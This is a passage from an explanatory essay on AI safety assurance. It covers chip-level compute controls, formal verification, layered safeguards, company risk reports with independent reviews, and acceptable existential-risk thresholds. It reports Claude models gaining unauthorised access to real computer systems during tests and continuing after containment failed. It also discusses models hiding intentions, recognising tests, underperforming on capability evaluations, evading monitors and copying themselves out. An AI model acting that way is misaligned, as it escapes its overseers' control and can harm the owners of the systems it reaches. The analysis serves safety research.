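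They estimate that a major outside effort costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version. If it is easy to add to existing chips, deployment could follow within two to four years. They estimate that building it into new chips would take longer, 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. That allows one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to make the previous generation useless for the most advanced AI. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme costing about $30 million, which would develop the technology only far enough for industry to finish it.

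The reports' target was deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres. Even if a chipmaker had begun work when the reports came out in April 2025, chips with built-in controls would not have displaced older chips until about the end of 2028 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2033. Only controls added through firmware or retrofitted parts could have met the target.

Running the controls might take only a modest amount of computing power. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting everything an Nvidia H100 chip sends to the wider network would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting the faster links between neighbouring chips would take about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to and from the chip's memory about 11%. They guess that owners would normally tolerate an extra cost of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it. These figures exclude the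 enclosure, which must release up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip while preventing physical access.

### A training cap between two rivals

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each suspects the other of cheating, and neither will let foreign inspectors look at its models. Petrie and Aarne have worked out a way to count the calculations.

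Before a training run, each chip stays off long enough to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor starts a new count at zero. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log of how many calculations each contributing chip has done. The receiving chip's guarantee processor merges that log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip. The finished model comes with a list of every chip that contributed to it.

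The log has a separate entry for each chip because a single running total, though simpler, would count some work twice. For example, one chip might do 2,000 calculations and pass the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. Adding the returned total of 3,000 to the first chip's 2,000 would give 5,000, when the real number is 3,000. Even with separate entries, the log is small, at about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

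The obvious way to cheat is to split a large run into smaller ones and disguise the results of one as ordinary training data for the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could certify that incoming data came from people. Alternatively, the system could accept large amounts of outside data only if they were at least three months old. Under a cap of 10^26, reaching 10^27 would then take about ten runs and, by their estimate, at least 30 months. Cheating would still be possible, but the other state would have a long time to notice.

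The chips then combine their logs into one signed statement that the model used fewer than 10^26 calculations. The rival doesn't learn the exact number or anything about the design.

This covers only the models a state admits to training. To show that it trained no others in secret, the state also has to account for what its chips were doing the rest of the time. In 30 days, 100,000 chips that each do 10^15 calculations a second can do about 2.6 × 10^26. If records cover only half of that, the other half is enough to train a forbidden model. A secret project could also save its progress from month to month, so the records have to account for nearly all the computing capacity, including idle time. They also have to cover nearly all the chips, which is why Aarne and Petrie want registers, inspections of chip factories and intelligence agencies looking for secret data centres.

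The two states must also choose between reporting and enforcement. With reporting alone, either state can quit at any time, but the other will see the records stop and can respond at once. With enforcement, the chips halt any run that reaches the cap, and neither state can raise the cap without the other's signature. But a state that secretly found a way around the rules could get ahead while its rival's chips still enforced them. Aarne and Petrie think reporting would probably be more stable for this reason, unless a few hours of cheating could give one state a decisive advantage.

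Would the states keep to the deal at all? Aarne and Petrie argue that they might if each sees at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in an unrestrained race. A simple version of the calculation gives a similar answer. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning the race 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0. If the first state to break the deal has a 75% chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe is c, cheating is worth

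(1 − c) × 0.75 × 1.5.

This is less than 1 if c is above about 11%. But if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, c has to be above a third. If cheating goes unnoticed for longer and gives a 90% chance of winning, the 11% threshold rises to about 26%. Good monitoring therefore makes an agreement possible between states that are less worried about AI, though it can't help if one of them hardly worries at all. The model assumes that an agreement prevents the major risks from AI, which a cap on training may not do.

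### Chips that run only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro want chips to enforce much more than a count. Their "provably compliant hardware" would check that an action meets a formal specification before allowing it. AI chips built this way would refuse to run any program without a proof. They would apply the approach first to nuclear weapons and dangerous biology laboratories, then to AI chips and the factories that make them.

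Tegmark and Omohundro compare the system to drug regulation, in which a company must show that a drug meets safety standards before selling it. Society would still choose the standards for AI, but the hardware would enforce them automatically. A separate set of formal rules would govern changes to the standards, for instance by defining how people vote on them. They say that breaking the rules would be "provably physically impossible", rather than just illegal.

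Nobody has shown this for a real chip, so "provably compliant" describes a goal. A real chip can differ from its description, as the traffic lights with the miswired lamp did. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of open research problems includes a formal theory of hardware that puts limits on such differences, and a way to prove that sensors would detect every physically possible attack.

If someone built a chip that ran only programs proven to meet a safety specification, it would come much closer to limiting harm than a training cap does, because the specification could forbid dangerous actions directly. But it would lose the main attraction of hardware controls, that they work on an AI nobody understands. Every program would need a precise definition of safety and a proof that it complies. Today's leading models have no such proof, so the chip would not run them.

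### Physical limits on robots

Robin Young, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, turns to hardware because of doubts about software. Young's three-page research summary, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), reports two theoretical results about the limits of software and proposes physical limits as a backstop.

Young considers an AI that checks whether it has understood its instructions, in a simplified case where each ambiguous term has two possible meanings and each constraint rules out some combinations. The AI has to find out whether any reading satisfies all the constraints. With 50 such terms there are about 10^15 possible readings. Young proves that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of equally hard problems. No known method solves any of them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

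Young overstates the result in concluding that any practical system making such judgements quickly must be using shortcuts that leave some cases unchecked. The result is about the hardest cases, and Tegmark and Omohundro note that existing programs do an excellent job on practical examples of this kind of problem. The result also matters less for guaranteed safe AI, which doesn't rely on the AI to interpret ambiguous words.

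The other result is that no specification can fully capture an ambiguous concept such as harm. Young treats what counts as harm as an uncertain quantity, measures how much of that uncertainty a specification removes, and concludes that some always remains. But information theory alone implies only that a specification can't remove more uncertainty than there was. To show that some is left over, Young has to assume that harm depends on things outside the specification, which is already most of the conclusion. An incomplete specification can still be safe if it forbids more than it needs to. For example, a rule that a robot must never move faster than a slow walk is a poor definition of harm, but it would prevent many injuries.

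Young similarly proposes physical parts that would limit how fast a robot can move, how hard it can push and how far it can reach, whatever its software does. They would work like a circuit breaker, which trips whenever the current is too high. Young presents the hardware proposal as a framework still under development and doesn't prove any limit for a real machine.

Hardware limits make sense for robots because force and speed cause the injuries. A weak enough motor can't break a bone by pushing, even if its software is hostile. This approach is harder to apply to an AI in a data centre. An AI that helps someone design a virus does so without exerting force, and no physical quantity in the chip distinguishes that work from designing a vaccine.

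### From a limit on computing to a limit on harm

Controls built into AI chips limit how much computing can be done, where it can be done, how long it can run, or how data can move. The table shows what each control would bound if it worked perfectly, and how a catastrophe could still happen.

| Control | What it bounds | How harm could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | A chip's distance from a trusted server | Someone misuses AI in an approved country |
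| Expiring licence | How long a chip works after the authority stops renewing | The harm comes before the licence runs out |
| Training cap | Calculations used to make one model | A better method produces a dangerous model below the cap |
| Restriction on links | The number of chips working together | A small cluster runs a dangerous model trained elsewhere |
| Limit on outgoing data | How fast someone can copy a model out | Someone misuses the model without stealing it |

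A training cap bounds the risk of catastrophe only if there is also a known limit on the probability that AI made within the cap causes one, and the chips can't provide that limit. The chance of a catastrophe from AI is then at most the chance that somebody breaks the cap plus the chance of a catastrophe while everyone obeys it. If, for illustration, these were 0.1% and 1%, the total would be 1.1%, and a perfect cap would lower it only to 1%.

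Limiting computation may reduce danger, because more computation generally makes models more capable, and a model that can't do something dangerous can't help anyone else do it. But Ammann and Dalrymple themselves call training computation an imperfect stand-in for capability. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If their methods became twice as efficient every year, after three years a cap of 10^26 operations would allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 at the start. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state under a cap could also use its spare chips to run AI systems that do research, which would speed up the search for better methods.

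Developers might also combine several permitted models into one more powerful system. Petrie and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that combining or further training models outside the controlled chips would add more capability than a tenfold increase in computing power would. A cautious regulator could lower the cap to compensate, but the new limit would be an estimate because it would rest on an informed guess.

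Malicious use is a harder problem because it often depends on what people do with the results. A company looking for weaknesses in its own network and a criminal looking for a way in may run the same computation. According to its designers, a flexHEG chip can't distinguish the two uses. It could block some recognisable dangers, such as training on certain biological data, and a licence could keep chips away from known criminals, but neither measure would quantify the remaining risk.

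Aarne and Petrie respond to the worry about better methods by arguing that whoever has the most computing power also benefits from them, so the best-equipped developers should stay ahead and can build defences before weaker groups catch up. On this view, governments only need to control the most advanced AI at any given time. The argument may work for cyberattacks, where the same AI that finds a flaw can help fix it. It is less convincing for a new pandemic, since a vaccine design is not much use until factories have made the vaccine and people have taken it.

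Controls could instead target what a model can do, which is much closer to what people worry about. A chip might halt training whenever a model scores too high on a test of dangerous skills. But a developer could train a model to score low on purpose, and Petrie and colleagues call making tests resistant to this a very difficult open problem. They think chips might be able to show that no such training took place, though doing so without exposing the developer's secrets would also be very hard.

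## The case for layered safeguards and evidence instead of guarantees

Chip controls can't show how dangerous the permitted AI is, and a gatekeeper's proof is only as reliable as its world model and specification. Sceptics think nobody will fill these gaps before AI becomes dangerous. They would rather study what each system can do, use several safeguards to prevent a catastrophe, and monitor the system in use. Most AI developers already work roughly this way.

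### Why sceptics doubt that a guarantee will come in time

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term. Engineers can prove things about a program because it consists of symbols that follow exact rules, but nobody has a complete set of such rules for a human body or an election. Dickson thinks that guarantees about physical systems can at best cover a rough approximation of the system over a short period.

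One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that internal bugs would not make the landing software fail. The verification did not cover the descent itself or the effects of a defective transistor in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so flawless software would cut the chance of failure only from 50% to 40%.

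He also asks why nobody has proofs about the physical world already. A drone that provably could not crash would be worth a lot of money today, whatever happens with AI, so if such a proof were practical, some company would probably be advertising it.

Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but sees little sign that it will soon supply the models and measurements that the proofs need. Experts have already spent millions of hours on those problems, so he doubts that adding human-level AI workers would transform them. Superhuman AI might transform them, but by then the guarantees would be too late.

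Dickson's forecast has held so far, although ARIA changed course before building the demonstration that would have tested it. He is less fair to his opponents, whom he describes as mostly seeking failure rates of zero. Tegmark and Omohundro sometimes write that way, but guaranteed safe AI can use an upper limit on the probability of harm instead, and a narrow requirement may need a much simpler model than those he has in mind.

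Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who builds tools for checking software, takes a similar view. He maintained Hypothesis, which tests programs by generating random inputs and checking that some property always holds. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes the property people want, the specification that should ensure it, the program that implements the specification, and reality. Mistakes can enter at each step, and the miswired lamp in the traffic lights was a mistake at the last one, between the program and reality.

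Hatfield-Dodds sorts the proposals for AI into three kinds and thinks none is enough. The most direct is to prove things about a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Even a small model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating them as exact real numbers simplifies the mathematics, but computers round numbers, which sometimes causes bugs, so a proof that ignores rounding may not apply to the network that is running.

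Guaranteed safe AI avoids this problem by analysing an AI's effects instead of its weights. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the difficulty, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

Hatfield-Dodds is more supportive of having AI write formally verified software, which ARIA now favours. But he doubts that ordinary software will beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so he expects people to keep using neural networks for those tasks and still have to manage the risks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the opposite, but the code they hope to extract from neural networks has yet to replace those networks, so Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger argument for now.

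He also thinks AI would not stay restricted to being a tool, because a user could ask the tool what to do next, have a robot carry out the answer, and repeat. This is a good objection to relying on tools alone, but it doesn't apply to a gatekeeper, which would check each action wherever it came from.

### What the alternative consists of

The alternative to a guarantee is a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with an overall claim, breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case can include a mathematical proof, but it can also rely on tests, past experience and expert judgement.

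Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case for the company's most capable models at the time. One part covers misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic lists eight ways such an AI could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, copying itself out of the company or tampering with the training of later models. It then defends eight claims that together are supposed to show that the risk is low.

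The most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs. Several of the other claims depend on it. For instance, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely partly because it has not seen any, which is reassuring only if it would have noticed such misalignment. Another claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient. A danger missing from the threat model weakens the safety case in the same way that a missing side effect weakens a proof, so Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about world models also applies to the method he prefers, although that method isn't presented as a guarantee.

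The practical safeguards work at different stages. Before a model is widely used, evaluations test whether it has dangerous abilities and whether it behaves well. While it works, automated monitors read records of its actions, and filters can block an action before it happens. Security measures protect the model's files from theft, keep the model inside a restricted computing environment (a sandbox), and require a review before its changes to important code take effect.

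Staged release means giving a model to staff or a few trusted users first, then widening access as people learn how it behaves. A developer can also keep a model to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public one. Holding back a release doesn't remove the risk from use inside the company, though, and Anthropic thinks misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through use by outside customers.

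### When layers multiply protection

Suppose three safeguards each let through one dangerous action in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three miss only one dangerous action in a million. As with backup systems, though, a developer can't safely assume independence.

The correct calculation multiplies the first safeguard's failure rate by the second's rate *among the actions that got past the first*, and then by the third's rate among those that got past both. An action that gets past one safeguard may well be more likely than others to get past the rest. If the first safeguard has a failure rate of one in a hundred, and the second and third each miss half of what reaches them, the combined failure rate is one in 400. If all three fail on exactly the same actions, the combined rate is still one in a hundred, and two of the safeguards add nothing. Without knowing how the failures are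 related, a developer can say only that the combination is at least as good as its best single layer.

The same problem affects repeated attempts. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times to cause great harm, and that the company would probably catch at least one attempt and respond. If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 2.8% chance of missing ten in a row. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitor can't recognise that kind of attempt at all. Then the chance of missing all ten rises to about 12.5%, and the chance of missing every attempt stays above 10% however many the model makes.

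Real safeguards have failed together. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The filters that normally limit Claude's hacking were off, as is usual in such tests. Running without them is reasonable in an isolated environment, but these tests were not isolated.

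Detection was slow as well. Anthropic did not find the fourth case, which dated from January, until August, when it was gathering records to share with an outside evaluator. Its first search, through about 141,000 records, had missed the set that included this case. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the incidents on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models continued after the containment failed, when a better-behaved model might have stopped.

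A layer can also be partly missing for a long time before anyone notices. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse, and so lowered its assessment of past safety. Anyone multiplying the safeguards' failure rates during those months would have included a filter that was partly absent.

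Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they work in different ways. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million records flagged by the first stage of its wider search. That is probably the only practical way to read so many, but if Claude overlooks some kind of misconduct in its own work, it may overlook it in the records too. The limit on outgoing data that some researchers want to build into AI chips, if it failed, would fail for different reasons. Hardware controls and proofs may therefore be useful extra layers even if neither can bound the total risk.

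### How outsiders judge the risk today

Companies mostly describe catastrophic risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Axios reported that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Neither phrase gives a probability, so readers can't tell whether the company means one chance in a thousand or one in a million.

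METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, reviews many of these assessments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

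METR's reviewers accepted the estimate but did not think the evidence ruled out something worse, which a bound would have to do. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company reasons that it can't publish everything, since some information would help criminals or competitors, so independent experts should examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

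Another part of the August report concerned models that automate research and development, including AI research, which could produce dangerous systems faster than anyone can prepare for them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers move faster.

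Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce systems able to overpower states. She also considers companies' current safety claims too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

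### Does the evidence get weaker as AI improves?

Advocates of guarantees reply that this kind of evidence will fail when people need it most. Limited capability is reassuring only while it lasts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR already gave limited capability as part of its reason for agreeing with Anthropic, and by October 2026 it was the main reason.

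Tests also become less informative as models become more capable. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were scoring near the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer measure the full extent of the models' abilities. METR (2026) found that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this claim.

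A model that can recognise tests or hide its intentions creates a worse problem, because its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. If its tests would expose such a model 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 1.1%. If the model hides well enough that the tests would expose it only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 9.1%. The test result is the same in both cases, so the developer has to know how well the model can hide to judge how much a clean result should lower its estimate.

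This is why Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities matters so much. The company acknowledges that the claim may be wrong, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic assessment, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about whether models' awareness of being tested had weakened the results. The Anthropic researcher evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is also very worried about future ones.

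The sceptics answer that a proof about the wrong model can be worse than openly incomplete evidence, because people trust it more. An example with invented numbers shows when they are right. Suppose ordinary safeguards alone leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. A developer then obtains a proof that the chance is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its world model is badly wrong. If the developer drops the other safeguards, and a wrong model leads to catastrophe half the time, the total risk is about one in 200, five times the risk with ordinary safeguards alone.

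If the developer keeps the safeguards and they work just as well when the world model is wrong, the risk falls to about one in 90,000, far lower than the safeguards could achieve alone. But this figure again depends on the world model and the safeguards failing independently, and that assumption could easily be wrong. The same people may have designed both the world model and the monitors, and may have overlooked the same danger in both.

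The danger of false confidence is therefore a strong argument against replacing safeguards with a proof, but a weak one against adding a proof to them. Most people in the debate accept this. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods. Dickson expects it to make cars and drones safer, and thinks developers should verify the code of AI systems that run power plants and water treatment. On the other side, Dalrymple and his co-authors want testing to continue alongside proof, and accept that their guarantees hold only relative to a world model.

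They still disagree about what to do if AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe before anyone has a sound guarantee or much better evidence. Tegmark and Omohundro would not let such a system run without a proof. Cotra thinks companies should slow down when they need to, but that lasting safety will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries. Those standards would have to specify how much risk is acceptable, because the word "low" doesn't set a limit.

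## How an acceptable level of existential risk might be set

Suppose a government ruled that the risk of human extinction from AI must stay below one in a million. A developer couldn't tell whether it was complying, because the rule sets no time period and doesn't define whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them combined. A limit of one in a million per year allows about a hundred times as much risk as one in a million per century.

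### What a complete limit has to specify

A usable limit specifies the harm, its maximum probability, the time period, the AI systems covered, and whether it counts all the risk or only the risk that AI adds.

People often leave even the harm vague. Benthall (2026) quotes an AI researcher's phrase in the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* and asks which outcomes are similarly bad. The answer matters because a limit on extinction alone would permit a future in which everyone survives under the permanent control of machines.

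If the yearly chance of existential catastrophe, p, stays the same, the chance over n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to n × p when n × p is small. A yearly risk of one in 100 million is therefore about one in a million over a century, and a yearly risk of one in 10,000 is about 1%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that measuring risk over 12 months would suit companies' yearly planning but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

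Rocket launch regulation gives an example of coverage. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same overall. With separate limits, a company that could invent new categories of danger, each with its own allowance, could take as much risk as it liked.

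For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds. They would measure the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The size of the increase depends on what would happen without the AI being assessed. Suppose five companies are each about to release an AI, and any one of the releases would create a 10% chance of catastrophe, with the others adding almost nothing. Each company can truthfully say that its rivals will go ahead anyway, so its own release adds almost no risk. All five releases would then pass the test, even though together they create a 10% risk.

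As in the grid example, the limit in Dalrymple's draft specification for ARIA covers only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. This is stricter than asking whether the AI makes people safer overall. Suppose humanity faces a 3% risk of extinction without the AI. The AI removes two percentage points of that risk but adds one, so the total falls to 2%. ARIA's measure counts the one point the AI adds and does not subtract the two it removes. The measure doesn't help with the five companies, though, because the rivals' systems would still exist if one AI did nothing.

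### The natural background

The best-known figure for an acceptable level of risk comes from Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook and one of the researchers behind guaranteed safe AI. In December 2025 he gave pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He thought humanity would accept a level "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" as reasonable.

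That figure is plausible for asteroids. The one that killed the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago, and impacts on that scale are very rare. The survival of our own species is much weaker evidence of a low extinction risk. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the natural rate of extinction at about one in 100,000 a year. Even that limit is too optimistic, because nobody would be here to count the years if humans had died out.

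The argument for using the background rate is that people already live with it, and adding a risk of the same size would at most double the total. But people may tolerate the risk from asteroids only because they can't easily stop them, and astronomers search for dangerous ones in the hope that somebody could deflect them. Asteroids are also a natural hazard, and the existence of a natural risk doesn't excuse someone who imposes a risk on others, even a smaller one.

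Russell has given other versions. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he said that if a nuclear meltdown risk of one in ten million a year is acceptable, the figure for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports the comparison with a meltdown risk of one in a million. Russell told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (January 2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be "zero".

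A demand for zero existential risk can't be meant literally. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström observes that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. He would not object to an AI with a risk of 10^−30, which he puts below the risk of crossing a street. The dispute is therefore about where above that figure to set the limit.

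### What nuclear and aviation regulators accept

America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, sets its main safety goals relative to other dangers. For an average person living near a power plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents that Americans face. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the annual risk from reactor accidents should be at most one in two million. The same ratio applies to cancer deaths in the surrounding population.

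If this ratio were applied to extinction, the limit for AI would depend heavily on which other risks it was compared with. If asteroids and other natural dangers carry a risk of one in 100 million a year, the limit for AI would be one in 100 billion, a thousand times lower than Russell's figure. If the comparison also included nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and these carried a risk of one in 1,000 a year, the limit would rise to one in a million because people had created other dangers.

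The American figure for damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, which is much looser than either of Russell's meltdown figures. It also has less authority than the health goals. The NRC (1997) noted that its original policy statement set no number for core damage, and the Commission later rejected its advisers' proposal to make the figure a fundamental goal. Applying Russell's ratio between a meltdown and extinction to this figure would give an extinction limit of between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year. But that ratio is very lenient towards AI, because it treats extinction as only ten to a hundred times worse than a meltdown, which may kill nobody if the containment building holds.

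According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulation treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

American aviation limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. With that failure rate, an AI running non-stop for a year would have about a one in 114,000 chance of failing, nearly 900 times Russell's limit. A million copies would together have about nine such failures a year.

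| Standard | Harm | Limit | The same rate over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's figure | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in a million |
| British nuclear power, "broadly acceptable" | Death of a member of the public | 1 in a million per plant per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| American nuclear power | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | 1 in 100 |
| American aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 1 in 1,100 for an aircraft that never lands |

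These limits are hard to apply to AI because most of them protect individuals. Many regulators allow an activity to expose each person to a one in a million risk of death per year. An AI with a one in a million yearly risk of causing human extinction would meet that standard, since each person would face the same risk. But a power plant that meets the standard might endanger a few thousand people, while the AI would endanger eight billion. Anyone who considers a risk of human extinction worse than an equal risk of one person's death needs a stricter limit for AI.

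After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and the industry fixes it, so regulators can correct a risk estimate that was too optimistic. Nobody would be left to make that correction after human extinction. This is a reason to leave a wide margin for error, although it doesn't determine how wide the margin should be.

### Lower probabilities for larger harms

Many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people. They plot the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people against that number, and draw a line that the frequency must stay below. On a simple version of this line, the maximum frequency is ten times lower for ten times as many deaths.

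Countries differ widely in how much risk they accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion a year, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland.

Extinction would kill eight million times as many people as an accident with 1,000 deaths. If the acceptable annual probability falls in proportion to the increase in deaths, the British limit becomes about one in 8 trillion and the Swiss limit one in 8 × 10^17. If it instead falls a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, the British limit becomes one in 6 × 10^19. The natural risk from asteroids is already far above all three limits.

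The curves still support a lower limit for extinction than for any industrial accident, but they can't be used to set its value. Regulators drew them for accidents with thousands of deaths at most, and extending them to billions of deaths turns small differences in slope into enormous differences in the limit.

### Costs, benefits and delay

A cost-benefit analysis compares the expected number of deaths (the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill) with what people gain by taking the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates expected deaths to explain why he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute, although he doesn't know how worried to be. He argues that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

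Häggström applies the same arithmetic to releasing a single AI model. A one in a million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. If a society spends up to $10 million to prevent one expected death, those deaths count as a cost of $80 billion, and a very successful model might be worth more than that.

Counting future generations reverses the answer, because it lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of more than a million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. A one in a million risk then means 10 billion expected deaths, valued at $100 quadrillion. That is hundreds of times the world's yearly output, and no product could justify it. Häggström takes the expected deaths seriously but won't decide on them alone, because decision theorists have never agreed how to handle tiny probabilities of vast harms. He also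 thinks future generations are a distraction when AI might kill people who are alive now.

Measuring the benefits is difficult too. Maritime regulators used data from aviation to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues warn that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances. Revenue also doesn't show how benefits and risks are distributed, since a company keeps its revenue while everyone else bears most of the risk.

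The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development leads to extinction, a much higher limit than Russell's. He calls this number his "Faust parameter". According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that plenty of other things could wipe out humanity, and AI might save us from them. Accepting the 2% can make sense if those other dangers are large enough. For example, if they carry a 10% risk of extinction and AI would halve it, AI removes 5% and adds 2%. If they carry only a 1% risk, even eliminating it would not offset the 2% that AI adds.

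But the usual alternative to building advanced AI now is building it later, and people might die in the meantime whom it could have saved. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could justify the delay if it cut that risk by a thirteenth, while someone who puts it at one in a million could not justify a year's delay on these grounds.

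Delaying AI delays its benefits, which is a serious objection to waiting until the risk falls to one in 100 million, however long that takes. The objection is weak while the risk is several per cent and safety research is making progress. Counting future generations further strengthens the case for waiting, unless the delay exposes humanity to some other danger that AI would have removed.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

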